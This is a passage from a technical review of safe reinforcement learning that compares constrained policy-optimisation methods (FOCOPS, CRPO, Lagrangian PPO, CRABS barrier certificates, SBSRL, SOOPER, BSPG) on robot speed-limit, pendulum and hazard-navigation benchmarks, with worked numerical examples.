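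The paper compared FOCOPS with CPO and with Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO on its six speed-limit tasks, and FOCOPS earned the most on five of them. On the sixth, the planar cheetah, the Lagrangian version of TRPO earned slightly more but exceeded the budget by nearly 9%. Some of the differences were very large. With the humanoid and a budget of 20.14, FOCOPS earned 4,530 at a cost of 18.6, while the Lagrangian version of PPO earned 471 at a cost of 18.9, so its learning shortfall was at least about 4,060.

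The order was reversed in CRAX, where at the loosest limit the FOCOPS humanoid earned a reward of only 228 at a cost of 3.1, and the Lagrangian version of PPO earned 2,443 at a cost of 12.0. CRAX uses a different cost, episode length and network. Tomilin and colleagues also tuned FOCOPS on two tasks with a rolling point robot and one with a robot arm, none of which involves walking. FOCOPS may therefore have failed on the humanoid because of its settings rather than its two-step update.

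### How much return the CRAX humanoids missed

At the strictest limit, the best humanoid within the budget was trained with PPOPID, the PID version of PPO, and earned 903. Mixing two other policies could have produced a much higher return. CRPO earned 2,846 at a cost of 36.3, which is over the budget, and a policy trained with a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost earned 887 at a cost of 1.5. If an operator chose the CRPO policy at random for about 68% of episodes and the fixed-penalty policy for the rest, the average cost would be 25 and the average return about 2,210. The next table repeats the calculation at each limit.

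| Limit | Best learned safe return | CRPO's return and cost | Return of the mixture at a cost of 25 | Shortfall of the best learned policy, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 m/s | 2,443 | 2,824 at 29.0 | 2,738 | 295 |
| 1.06 m/s | 1,786 | 2,953 at 30.0 | 2,715 | 929 |
| 0.71 m/s | 903 | 2,846 at 36.3 | 2,210 | 1,307 |

From the loosest speed limit to the strictest, the best learned return falls by about 1,540, while the mixture's return falls by only about 530. Most of the decline in the best learned return therefore seems to come from methods learning worse policies under stricter limits rather than from the lower limit itself, though these averages over ten training runs are somewhat noisy.

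CRPO's return barely changed with the limit, which suggests that much of it came from staying upright. PPO's results are too inconsistent to show how much return the limit takes away. PPO is trained without the limit, so its return should be about the same at all three levels, but it averaged 5,376, 5,966 and 2,583. At the strictest limit, CRPO's return was higher than PPO's, so a score that divided the first by the second would exceed 1. If 5,966 is close to the highest possible return, the mixture keeps 37% of it at the strictest limit, more than the 26% that a reward for speed alone would allow.

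### Violations during training

Stooke and colleagues added up the cost above the budget over all training iterations. The measure of excess cost that Tomilin and colleagues use is a scaled version of this sum. If C(t) is the cost per episode after t training steps, and training runs from T₀ to T₁, their cumulative violation is

1 / (d·(T₁ − T₀)) · ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt.

In one cycle of the ordinary run in the oscillation example, the cost exceeds the budget by 10 in two of the six iterations, so the average overshoot is about 3.3. The measure is therefore 3.3/25 ≈ 0.13.

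Tomilin and colleagues tracked PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID, FOCOPS and P3O. P3O multiplies its penalty on cost by 1.1 when the agent exceeds the budget and by 0.9 when it doesn't. Under the humanoid's loosest limit, all four finished within the budget, but only FOCOPS stayed within it throughout training. This is weak evidence in favour of FOCOPS, because its humanoid hardly learned to move and so had few chances to speed. Two methods outside this comparison finished over the budget. CRPO ended at 29.0, and PPOSauté, which adds the remaining budget to the agent's observations, ended at 480.5.

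P3O's average overshoot on this task was more than the full budget, a cumulative violation above 1. This could happen even if the humanoid was speeding for only a small part of training. PPO's final cost was 1,153, so an agent that behaved like PPO for about 2% of training and then stayed within the budget would have an average overshoot of 25. P3O's penalty starts at 0.01 and takes 49 increases to reach 1, which may give the robot time to learn to run before the penalty has much effect. The ant on the circle task had a similar problem when its multiplier stayed low until it could run.

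Despite its violations, P3O finished with a return of 1,626 on the humanoid, about a third less than the two Lagrangian methods. Across CRAX's eight easiest tasks, however, P3O learned fastest on average. Tomilin and colleagues measure learning speed as the average return over training divided by the best final return that any constrained method reached on the task. P3O scored 0.59, PPO-Lagrangian 0.51 and PPOPID 0.48.

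PPOPID had less cumulative violation than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the budget, which supports the case for PID control. On the humanoid, their final results were almost the same, with PPOPID earning a reward of 2,416 at a cost of 14.3 and PPO-Lagrangian earning 2,443 at a cost of 12.0.

### When the Lagrangian method leaves its budget unspent

With a different learning algorithm, the same multiplier rule can also leave the cost far below the budget. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) reuses experience from earlier policies, whereas PPO learns only from data that its current policy has just collected. Tomilin and colleagues compared Lagrangian versions of both on four tasks, with 500 million training steps for each. SAC-Lagrangian finished at a cost of 0.4 on the ant's speed limit and 5.4 on a task where a point robot reaches goals among hazards. PPO-Lagrangian used most of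 its budget of 25 on both tasks and earned more reward.

A cost of 0.4 in 2,000 steps means the ant exceeds the speed limit on 0.02% of steps, while the budget allows 1.25%. If the ant's speed has Gaussian fluctuations, its average is about 3.5 standard deviations below the limit, and using the full budget would reduce that margin to 2.2. With a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, the ant would then run only about 0.13 m/s faster, which is 5% of the limit. A much larger loss of return would have to come from something else, such as a poor gait.

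The integral rule keeps lowering λ while the cost is below 25, so the penalty should eventually disappear. Training may have ended before that happened, or SAC-Lagrangian may have settled into a slow gait and kept it after the penalty was gone. A record of λ during training would show which. On a task where a humanoid has to move under a low ceiling, though, SAC-Lagrangian earned 4,988 within the budget, against 2,719 for PPO-Lagrangian.

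## Pendulum and cart-pole tasks: states from which recovery is impossible

A pole that leans too far may be impossible to bring back, because beyond a certain angle gravity is stronger than the motor, whereas a robot that breaks a speed limit can usually slow down again. The pole may still be far from the declared unsafe region when it reaches that angle, so an agent that watches only the region's boundary will turn back too late. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, designed four small tasks with this property and tried to solve them without any violations during training.

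### Four tasks with a pole

In *Upright* and *Tilt*, a motor turns a pendulum about a fixed pivot. In *Move* and *Swing*, the pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the agent controls only the cart. In the table, θ is the pole's angle from the vertical in radians (1.57 is horizontal), and x is the cart's position on a track from −1 to 1.

| Task | Reward at each step | Safe states | Steps per episode |
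|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | −θ² | θ within ±1.5 | 200 |
| Tilt | −(θ − θ_limit)², with θ_limit = −0.41 | θ within ±1.5 | 200 |
| Move | x² | θ within ±0.2, x within ±0.9 | 1,000 |
| Swing | θ² | θ within ±1.5, x within ±0.9 | 1,000 |

Entering an unsafe state ends the episode with a reward of −30. *Upright* is the easy comparison because its reward is highest where the pole is safest. Luo and Ma call the other three tasks "high-risk, high-reward" because the best policy has to move near the safety boundary.

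On *Move*, the cart earns 0.81 per step at the edge of its permitted range and would earn 1 at the end of the track, so the position limit removes at most 19% of the reward. Stopping 0.1 short of the limit lowers the reward to 0.64, a further loss of 0.17. The agent needs some margin because the cart can't brake immediately. To slow down without dropping the pole, it has to lean the pole backwards, which requires speeding up briefly first. The pole's angle limit of 0.2 radians, which is also the angle at which Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum* ends an episode, allows steady braking at only about a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. A cart that approaches the edge too fast will therefore violate a limit, even if its position and the pole's angle are both still within their limits.

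### The point of no return on Tilt

For the pendulum tasks, the simulator's equation shows exactly where recovery becomes impossible. In the source code reproduced in *OpenAI Pendulum-v0*, the angular acceleration is

15 sin θ + 3u,

where u is the motor's torque. A later implementation by Google (2020) has the same equation and constants, with a time step of 0.05 seconds. According to the documentation for Farama Foundation's *Pendulum*, the torque can range from −2 to 2, so the motor contributes at most 6 in either direction.

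Gravity and the motor balance where 15 sin θ = 6, at 0.41 radians, or about 24°. Closer to the vertical, the motor can pull the pole back. Farther out, gravity is stronger than the motor and its pull grows as the pole falls, so a pole at rest just beyond 0.41 will reach the declared boundary at 1.5 whatever the agent does. Luo and Ma placed the reward peak of *Tilt* at exactly this angle, on the negative side. The peak therefore lies on the effective boundary, even though it is more than a radian from the declared one.

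Speed matters as well as angle. While the motor applies full torque against a pole that is falling outwards, the quantity

½ω² + 15 cos θ + 6θ

stays constant, where ω is the outward speed and θ is the distance from the vertical. The pole can stop in time only if this quantity is no more than 16.22, its value for a pole at rest at the balance point. Solving for ω gives the fastest recoverable speed at each angle.

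| Angle from the vertical | Fastest outward speed from which the pole can recover |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 rad/s |
| 0.3 | 0.42 rad/s |
| 0.4 | 0.04 rad/s |
| 0.41 (balance point) | 0 |

On *Upright*, an agent can make a large error and still keep the pole from falling. At the reward peak of *Tilt*, the motor needs its full torque just to hold the pole still, and a single step at 95% of that torque would make a fall inevitable.

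The agent may get no signal of its mistake for some time. If the pole is at rest 0.01 radians past the balance point and the motor pushes back as hard as it can, the pole takes about 1.5 seconds, or 30 steps, to reach the declared boundary. Only the last of those steps counts as unsafe. Each tenfold reduction in the initial distance adds about 0.6 seconds, so the delay has no upper limit. Massiani and colleagues' result on finite penalties requires such a limit, so it doesn't directly cover this task.

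On *Tilt*, the constraint allows the pole to balance at the reward peak, so an agent with perfect control loses no reward by obeying it. Keeping a small margin also loses little. Holding the pole 0.1 radians short of the peak loses 0.01 per step, or 2 over an episode, while holding it vertical loses about 34. The difficulty is finding out how far the pole can lean without exceeding that limit even once.

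### Viable and irrecoverable states

Luo and Ma call a state viable if some policy can keep an agent that starts there out of the unsafe set forever. A state is irrecoverable if the designer has declared it safe but it isn't viable. An agent that must never enter the unsafe set therefore has to stay in viable states, which can't be identified from the designer's declaration alone.

Methods that learn from unsafe episodes can't reach zero violations during training. An agent can instead predict danger with a model of the dynamics. It can learn this model from safe experience alone if the model stays accurate slightly beyond what the agent has seen.

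### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function h that marks out a region which a given policy never leaves. It gives every state a number, and the certified region consists of the states where h is zero or more. Luo and Ma set three requirements:

1. h(s) ≥ 0 at every possible starting state.
2. h(s) < 0 at every unsafe state.
3. If h(s) ≥ 0 and the agent follows its policy for one step, then h ≥ 0 at every next state that the model considers possible.

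The first requirement places the agent inside the region at the start, and the third keeps it there at every step. The second excludes unsafe states from the region, so the agent never reaches an unsafe state. The region can't contain irrecoverable states either, because an agent that follows the policy from any state in the region stays safe forever. These guarantees depend on the true next state being in the model's set of possible next states.

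A valid certificate for the pendulum has to take speed into account. The distance to the declared boundary, h = 1.5 − |θ|, meets the first two requirements but fails the third, because from rest at 1.49 radians even full torque leaves the pole at about 1.51 after one step. Replacing 1.5 with 0.41 doesn't help, because a pole at 0.4 radians that is moving outwards at 1 radian per second will cross 0.41 on the next step.

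A certificate is also specific to one policy. On *Upright* and *Tilt*, the pole starts at 0.3 radians and moves back towards the vertical at 0.9 radians per second. A policy that always applied full torque towards the vertical would swing the pole past it at about 1.75 radians per second, too fast to stop on the other side. If a policy applied no torque, gravity would stop the pole before it reached the vertical, and the pole would fall back. Neither policy can have a certificate that covers this starting state, yet the state is viable because a policy that pushes more moderately is safe. Luo and Ma therefore train the certificate and the policy together.

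### How CRABS enlarges the certified region

Their algorithm, Co-trained Barrier Certificate for Safe RL (CRABS), starts from a policy that is safe but earns little. It writes the certificate as

h(s) = 1 − softplus(f(s) − f(s₀)) − B(s),

where f is a neural network, s₀ is the starting state and softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive. B is a fixed function that is close to 0 on typical safe states and designed to exceed 1 on unsafe ones. At the starting state h is about 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.31, and on unsafe states it is negative, whatever the network has learned. The first two requirements therefore hold automatically, and training only has to achieve the third.

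To train for the third requirement, CRABS searches for counterexamples. It keeps 10,000 candidate states and repeatedly moves them towards places inside the region from which the policy might leave it. It then adjusts the network to remove the violations it has found. The whole algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Explore inside the certified region. At each step the agent draws 100 noisy variations on its policy's action and takes one that, according to the model, keeps it in the region. If there is none, it follows the certified policy itself.
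2. Retrain the dynamics model on all the data collected so far.
3. Train a new certificate for the current policy, with a penalty for leaving out states that the previous region included.
4. Improve the policy's reward while keeping it certified.

The dynamics model has five neural networks, and the third requirement must hold for all five predictions. Where the agent has little data, the predictions tend to differ, so the requirement is harder to meet and the region stays small. As the agent collects data near the region's edge, the predictions converge and the region can grow. On *Move*, Luo and Ma's plots show this growth as the cart learns to travel left.

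### The experiment and its limits

Luo and Ma compared CRABS with SAC, CPO and two methods that learn about danger from recorded data before training starts, Recovery RL and Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL). Recovery RL estimates the risk of each action and switches to a second policy when the risk is too high. SQRL pre-trains a policy and a safety estimate in an easier setting, then adapts the policy to the real task. Each method had four runs per task. SAC and CPO started from a safe policy, while Recovery RL and SQRL received 40,000 steps of safe and unsafe data whose violations did not count.

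CRABS had no violations on any task. Every baseline had many, with at least 80 unsafe episodes even on the simple pendulum and several hundred on some tasks. Some CPO runs found a safe policy and then rarely failed, but others kept failing until training ended. Even if each CRABS run had a 17% chance of a violation, all 16 runs would be clean about 5% of the time. The result is therefore strong evidence that CRABS is safer than the baselines, but much weaker evidence that its true violation rate is close to zero.

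SAC earned the highest return on *Move* and *Swing*. CRABS learned faster at first and reached returns on all four tasks that Luo and Ma call reasonable. Because a violation ends the episode and loses all later reward, SAC probably earned its returns with policies that mostly stayed safe. If so, much of the gap arose because CRABS hadn't learned as good a policy, not because safety requires lower returns. Recovery RL's episodes on *Swing* eventually returned 15 to 20, which Luo and Ma describe as high. If those figures are plain totals over 1,000 steps, the pole's typical angle was only about 0.13 radians, so even a good policy stayed far from the declared limit of 1.5.

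The penalty of −30 came from tuning SAC. Raising the penalty to 100 reduced SAC's violations only slightly, to around 167, and SAC's return could stay below 2 after a million steps.

Luo and Ma also tried CRABS with a hand-designed, untrained certificate. This version earned little reward and had many violations. They suggest that the policy could not always find an action that stayed inside the fixed region, and that trying to satisfy the certificate interfered with improving the reward. The test covers only this certificate, so it doesn't show that an engineer with an accurate model would also fail.

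The count of zero violations begins only once the agent has a safe policy. To get that policy, Luo and Ma ran SAC for 100,000 steps, tested the policy every 10,000 steps and kept the first safe version. This preliminary run probably included falls. On *Move* and *Swing*, they also trained the first dynamics model on 500 safe episodes, which they produced by adding noise to the initial policy.

Luo and Ma don't claim a formal guarantee. The search for counterexamples can miss some, and the true next state may lie outside the five predictions. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a learner-verifier scheme that addresses part of this problem by formally checking the agent's actions against each certificate. The tasks are small, with two state variables for the pendulum and four for the cart, and Luo and Ma found that accurate dynamics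 models became harder to learn as the number of variables grew. Training took about 12 hours on one graphics card for most tasks and 60 hours for *Swing*, where the certificate took more than half the time.

### Guarantees on expected cost during training

More recent methods come with proofs, but for a weaker requirement. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires the expected total cost of every training episode to stay within a budget d.

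Their method, SBSRL, models the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. It draws M complete versions of the dynamics consistent with this model. Before each episode, it searches for the policy with the highest predicted return that meets two conditions. The predicted cost must be below d by at least a small margin under all M versions, and the policy must visit states that are uncertain enough to be worth learning about. When no safe policy meets the second condition, exploration stops and the agent adopts the best safe policy it can find.

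The safety theorem assumes that random disturbances are Gaussian, that the true dynamics differ from a prior model by no more than a known amount, and that at least one policy would stay below the budget by some margin under any dynamics within that amount of the model. Under these assumptions, there is a probability of at least 1 − 2δ that every policy the agent uses meets the budget, where δ is a small number that the designer chooses. The third assumption rules out a budget of zero, so the theorem can't guarantee the complete absence of violations that Luo and Ma wanted.

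The number of samples that the theorem requires can be very large. It has to be at least roughly

ln(1/δ) · exp(n(½B² + φ)),

where n is the number of state variables, B is the bound on the prior model's error and φ is a positive term that grows as the samples have to match the true dynamics more closely. With n = 2, B = 3 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives more than 24,000 samples even if φ is ignored. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their experiments with Gaussian processes. They describe the bound as a worst case and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

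A second theorem, which needs further assumptions about smoothness, guarantees that after a finite number of episodes, the final policy's return comes within a chosen tolerance of the highest return among policies whose cost is at least ξ below the budget. When the constraint is binding, that return is lower than the best one possible within the full budget. In the earlier example with policies A, B and C, a budget of 25 and ξ = 2 would leave 3.2 units of return outside the guarantee. The comparison also covers only policies that the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. If unsafe policies separate the best safe policy from the starting policy, the agent may never find it.

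The simulated tests were a pendulum and a cart-pole that had to swing up to a target position, with five runs on each. The pendulum's cost was its angular speed, with a budget of 6, and the cart's was its distance from the centre, with a budget of 1.5. SBSRL stayed within both budgets throughout training and came close to the best achievable return. A version that checked the cost only under the average prediction exceeded the budget on both tasks. Vignola and colleagues also compared three ways of drawing the samples, which gave final returns between −185 and −196 on the pendulum and about −275 on the cart-pole. Two had no violations, and the third exceeded the cart-pole budget by at most 0.025 on average. The main experiments used a fast sampling method that the theorem doesn't cover.

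For larger systems, Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks, which removes the guarantee. On five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a quadruped, this version stayed within budget in every training episode. They also tested it in three runs of 75 episodes on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind tyres. The budget of 15 applied to the kinetic energy lost in collisions and allowed light contact with the tyres. Training began with 25,000 steps recorded from a safe but mediocre policy, and the car improved on that policy while staying within its budget.

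In a cart-pole test, requiring more networks to agree moved the agent farther below its budget and slightly reduced its return, which is the same effect as widening a safety margin.

### Falling back on a safe policy

An agent can also explore freely as long as it could still finish the episode safely. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) give the agent a cautious policy from a simulator or recorded data. At each step, their method, SOOPER, makes a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. If this estimate plus the cost so far would reach the budget, the cautious policy takes over.

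Suppose the budget is 25, the agent has already incurred a cost of 10, and discounting is negligible. The agent may take its proposed action if the estimated further cost is 12, but the cautious policy acts instead if the estimate is 16. This rule accounts for irrecoverable states because an action that would leave the cautious policy unable to prevent a costly failure has a high estimated cost, even if nothing unsafe happens on that step.

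During planning, the agent treats each takeover as the end of the episode and receives the return the cautious policy is expected to earn from that point. It therefore learns to avoid takeovers whenever it can safely do better. Under assumptions similar to those for SBSRL, Wendl and colleagues prove that every episode's policy meets the budget with high probability. They also prove that the return lost relative to the best safe policy, averaged over all training episodes, shrinks towards zero as training continues.

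SOOPER met its constraints throughout training on five simulated tasks in which the cautious policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics, and also on a cart-pole controlled from camera images. On a real race car, it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward over five runs while staying within the budget.

Some guarantees allow violations early on or weaken as training continues. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent may break the constraint during an initial estimation phase, but the total violation is bounded and every later policy is safe with high probability. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that every policy used over T updates is safe with probability at least 1 − Tδ. For 99% confidence over 1,000 updates, δ has to be 0.00001.

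### What the agent has to know in advance

All these methods rely on prior knowledge, usually a safe policy or a model with a known error. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) acknowledges that an agent learning a barrier function from scratch will probably need many violations first. *SAMBA* (Cowen-Rivers, Moens and colleagues, 2020) accepts that violations will happen and tries only to make them rarer. Its agent starts with neither a safe policy nor a model, and limits the average cost of its worst episodes. *SAMBA* also points out that agents often explore by seeking out the states they know least about, which is dangerous for a careful agent because those are the unsafe ones. It therefore rewards exploration only close to states the agent has already visited, most of which should be safe.

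At the other extreme, the designer may know the dynamics exactly. Rabiee and Safari (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a pendulum whose motor is strong enough to hold it still at any angle. The reward peaks at 0.8 radians, and the declared safe region extends to about 2.6. Two hand-designed controllers could keep the pendulum safe near 0 and near 1.57 radians, but the region certified with them excluded the reward peak.

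Rabiee and Safari trained a third controller to bring the pole back to one of those two areas from farther away. They certified a state only if a simulation showed that one of the controllers could safely return the pole from it, so a poorly trained controller could not cause a violation. As the third controller improved, the certified region grew to include the reward peak. The agent then earned more reward than one that relied on the two original controllers, and neither agent had a violation during training. The pole could have rested safely at the peak all along, so the more restricted agent missed that reward because of insufficient learning.

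## Hazards scattered around a goal: methods that leave the budget unspent

An agent in the circle and speed-limit tasks has to give up reward throughout the episode to stay safe, but in a Goal task it has to do so only when a hazard lies between it and its target.

### The Goal tasks

In Safety Gym's Goal task, a robot drives to a marked circle on the floor. When it arrives, the goal moves to a new random position and everything else stays in place, so the robot reaches many goals in one episode. Ray and colleagues scatter hazards around the floor. The robot can drive through them, but each step in a hazard incurs a cost of 1. Level 0 has no hazards, Level 1 has some, and Level 2 has more, along with fragile vases that the robot must not touch. The robot senses hazards and goals with a simulated lidar.

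CRAX keeps this design but changes the cost and the layout. Level 1 has 12 hazards that the robot can drive through, and the cost rises from zero at a hazard's rim to a maximum at its centre. Levels 2 and 3 add eight solid obstacles and shrink the goals.

The reward at each step has two parts, a bonus for reaching a goal and a payment for progress,

α·(d_{t−1} − d_t),

where d_t is the distance to the goal at step t and α is a weight. Over a whole leg from one goal to the next, the progress payments add up to α times the distance at the start, whatever route the robot takes. A detour therefore loses no reward on that leg. It only takes time, which leaves room for fewer goals in the episode.

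A detour around a small hazard adds little distance. Suppose the goal is 2 units away and a hazard of radius 0.2 sits halfway. The direct route spends a fifth of its length inside the hazard, but the shortest safe route is only 2% longer. If the robot also keeps a safety margin of 0.1, the route is 4.5% longer. Most trips may need no detour. If eight such hazards were placed at random in an arena 4 units square, at least one would block a direct 2-unit trip only about a third of the time.

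### How much return the constraint takes away

Tomilin and colleagues plot one episode of CRAX's Level 1 Goal task for each of two agents. PPO, which ignores cost, goes straight through the hazards and reaches 33 goals. CRPO goes around most of them and reaches 31, or 6% fewer. Averages over ten training runs are consistent with this result at Level 1. The table shows average return and cost for the point robot, with a cost budget of 25.

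| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.6 at 100.4 | 30.0 at 97.3 | 25.7 at 192.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 at 24.9 | 16.7 at 7.3 | 7.0 at 18.8 |
| CRPO | 33.2 at 24.8 | 18.9 at 26.1 | 12.1 at 25.9 |
| P3O | 33.6 at 25.2 | 64.1 at 23.4 | 56.0 at 23.5 |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 at 25.1 | 73.3 at 24.6 | 63.6 at 26.6 |

At Level 1, CRPO cuts the cost by three-quarters and keeps 91% of PPO's return. FOCOPS gets a slightly higher return than PPO at a cost just over the budget. In a separate test with smaller policy updates, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 37.2 and a cost of 24.9. The constraint therefore seems to reduce return only slightly at this level, although PPO's return would probably also be higher with smaller updates.

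At Level 2, FOCOPS stays within the budget and its return is more than twice PPO's, so PPO's return can't be used to measure how much return the constraint takes away. FOCOPS's return does set a lower limit on how far the other methods fall short of the best safe policy. PPO-Lagrangian falls at least 56 points short and leaves 17.7 units of its budget unused. CRPO slightly exceeds its budget, but its return is only 2 points higher than PPO-Lagrangian's. Most of PPO-Lagrangian's shortfall therefore probably comes from poor navigation, which more budget alone would not fix.

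### Safety Gym's evaluation protocol and its 2019 results

Safety appeared to require giving up much more return when Ray and colleagues first tested these tasks. They recorded three numbers: the final policy's average return, its average cost per episode, and the cost rate over the whole of training. Between two agents that satisfy the constraint, one dominates if it is better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other. If one has a return of 20 and a cost rate of 0.020, and the other has a return of 18 and a cost rate of 0.015, neither dominates.

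The averages over environments use each agent's return and cost rate divided by PPO's. They also use a violation score, which is the agent's cost above the budget divided by PPO's cost above the budget. With a budget of 25, if PPO's cost is 60 and another agent's is 32, the second agent's violation score is 7/35 = 0.2. The next table gives the averages over all 18 constrained environments, with three training runs on each.

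| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO earned the highest reward of the three constrained methods, but it removed only about 40% of PPO's excess cost. Both Lagrangian methods came close to satisfying the constraint, so they rank above it. This ranking contradicts the 2017 experiments, in which CPO held its limit better than a Lagrangian method. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's result to approximation errors and infer that their environments are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out the failure predictor that had given CPO a stricter cost signal in 2017, and they warn that they tuned the methods by hand and may not have got the best performance from any of them.

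The low returns of the Lagrangian methods don't show that safety requires giving up this much reward. With the four-legged Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 5% of PPO's return, although Doggo learned to run well without the safety constraint. Ray and colleagues conclude that constrained methods struggle to learn safe walking. With the point robot, which doesn't have to learn to walk, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 57% of PPO's return.

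Training time may matter too. PPO-Lagrangian kept 35% of PPO's return on Safety Gym's Level 1 environments and 94% on the Level 1 Goal task in CRAX. The CRAX agents trained for 500 million steps, while Safety Gym's point and car robots trained for 10 million. The tasks and costs also differ, so we can't tell from these results how much of the gap is due to training time.

### When a step that raises reward also raises cost

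All these methods change the policy in small steps, guided by g_r and g_c, the gradients of return and cost. The gradients conflict when the angle between them is less than 90° (⟨g_r, g_c⟩ > 0), because a small step along g_r then raises both return and cost. Some papers give the angle as more than 90° because they use −g_c, the direction that lowers cost.

On a Goal task, the conflict between reward and cost depends on which part of the behaviour changes. A robot that drives faster reaches more goals, but if it ignores hazards it also crosses more of them. A robot that steers more accurately towards the gap between two hazards may increase return and reduce cost at once. The reward and cost gradients are averaged over many random layouts, so stretches with a clear route to the goal may weaken the conflict. On a speed-limit task, by contrast, every increase in speed above the limit adds both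 reward and risk.

Training usually strengthens the conflict between return and cost. The agent can improve within its budget as long as some change raises the return without raising the cost. At the best safe policy under a binding constraint, the gradients of return and cost normally point in exactly the same direction, so the agent can gain return only by accepting more cost.

### How CRPO switches between reward and cost

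*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) handles the conflict by working on one objective at a time. At each update, the algorithm estimates the current policy's cost from samples. If the estimate is no more than the budget plus a small tolerance, it takes one ordinary step to raise the return. Otherwise, it takes one step to lower the cost, ignoring the return. Once the agent is back within its budget, CRPO resumes raising the return at the next update, without waiting for a multiplier to fall.

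Xu and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of states and actions and under suitable settings, the return shortfall and any excess cost shrink at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of updates. Quadrupling the number of updates therefore halves the bound. The result applies to a policy drawn at random from those that passed the cost check during training.

That set of policies can have an average cost below the budget. Suppose that

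g_r = (5, 0) and g_c = (3, 4),

that the gradients stay the same, and that each step is 0.1 times a gradient. A reward step then adds 2.5 to the return and 1.5 to the cost. A cost step takes 1.5 off the return and 2.5 off the cost. Starting from a cost of 25, with no tolerance, the algorithm goes through the costs 26.5, 24, 25.5, 23, 24.5, 26, 23.5 and 25, and then repeats. The policies that pass the check have an average cost of 24. If the steps were ten times larger, the average would be 15, because each correction would carry the policy much farther below the limit.

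When a policy's cost is below the budget, CRPO follows the reward gradient regardless of how much budget is left. If learning stalls at a conservative policy with a cost of 10 under a budget of 25, the 15 unspent units don't affect the next update.

*Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduces Efficient Safe Policy Optimization (ESPO), which is meant to reduce this back-and-forth. ESPO sets a band around the budget, an idea from *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It raises the return when the cost is below the band, lowers the cost when it is above, and does both when it is inside. If the gradients conflict inside the band, ESPO removes the part of each that works against the other objective and takes a weighted average of what remains. It also collects more samples when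 the gradients conflict and fewer when they don't. Gu and colleagues report that ESPO needs 25–29% fewer samples than the methods they compare it with.

If the band extends below the budget, ESPO can settle at a cost below the budget. With the same gradients, equal weights and a band from 20 to 30, each step inside the band raises the return by 0.8 and lowers the cost by 0.8. The cost therefore falls until it leaves the band at 20. Below 20, ordinary reward steps raise it again, so it stays near 20 although the budget is 25. The return can keep growing, but about a fifth of the budget goes unused.

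These mechanisms do not always leave much of the budget unspent. Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on a cart-pole and a two-link swinging arm, each with two constraints, and averaged the results over ten runs. CRPO followed the limits almost exactly, while a Lagrangian method enforced them sometimes too strongly and sometimes too weakly, and earned less reward. On CRAX's Level 1 Goal task, CRPO also ended at a cost of 24.8.

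### Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient

By the boundary theorem, the best safe policy uses the whole budget when the constraint is binding. Fan and colleagues built this into an algorithm in August 2026. Their Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient (BSPG) adds together two directions, one that raises the return and one that moves the cost towards the budget:

g_r⊥ = g_r − (⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖²)·g_c

g_b = −(J_c − d)·g_c / ‖g_c‖

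update = g_r⊥ + η·g_b.

The first line removes the reward gradient's component along the cost gradient. A small step along g_r⊥ raises the return and leaves the cost almost unchanged. The second line lowers the cost when it is above d and raises it when it is below, in proportion to its distance from d. The coefficient η sets the weight of this correction.

With the gradients from the CRPO example, ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ = 15 and ‖g_c‖² = 25, so

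g_r⊥ = (5, 0) − 0.6·(3, 4) = (3.2, −2.4).

Suppose the current cost is 20 and the budget is 25. Then g_b = 5·(0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). With η = 0.4, the update is

(3.2, −2.4) + 0.4·(3, 4) = (4.4, −0.8).

A step of 0.1 times this update raises the return by 0.1 × 5 × 4.4 = 2.2 and the cost by 0.1 × (3 × 4.4 − 4 × 0.8) = 1.0. The table compares these predicted changes with those from CRPO at three starting costs.

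| Current cost | CRPO: return, cost | BSPG update | BSPG: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +2.5, +1.5 | (4.4, −0.8) | +2.2, +1.0 |
| 25 | +2.5, +1.5 | (3.2, −2.4) | +1.6, 0 |
| 30 | −1.5, −2.5 | (2.0, −4.0) | +1.0, −1.0 |

CRPO gains slightly more per step here below the budget. But at the limit, BSPG gains 1.6 per step at a constant cost, while CRPO has to alternate and averages 1.0 per step over its eight-step cycle.

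The update is also a Lagrangian step whose multiplier is computed from the current gradients and cost instead of a running total. In the example, the multiplier is 0.2 at a cost of 20, 0.6 at the budget and 1.0 at a cost of 30. At a cost of 10 it would be −0.6, so the update would reward cost. An ordinary Lagrangian method never does this, because its multiplier can't fall below zero.

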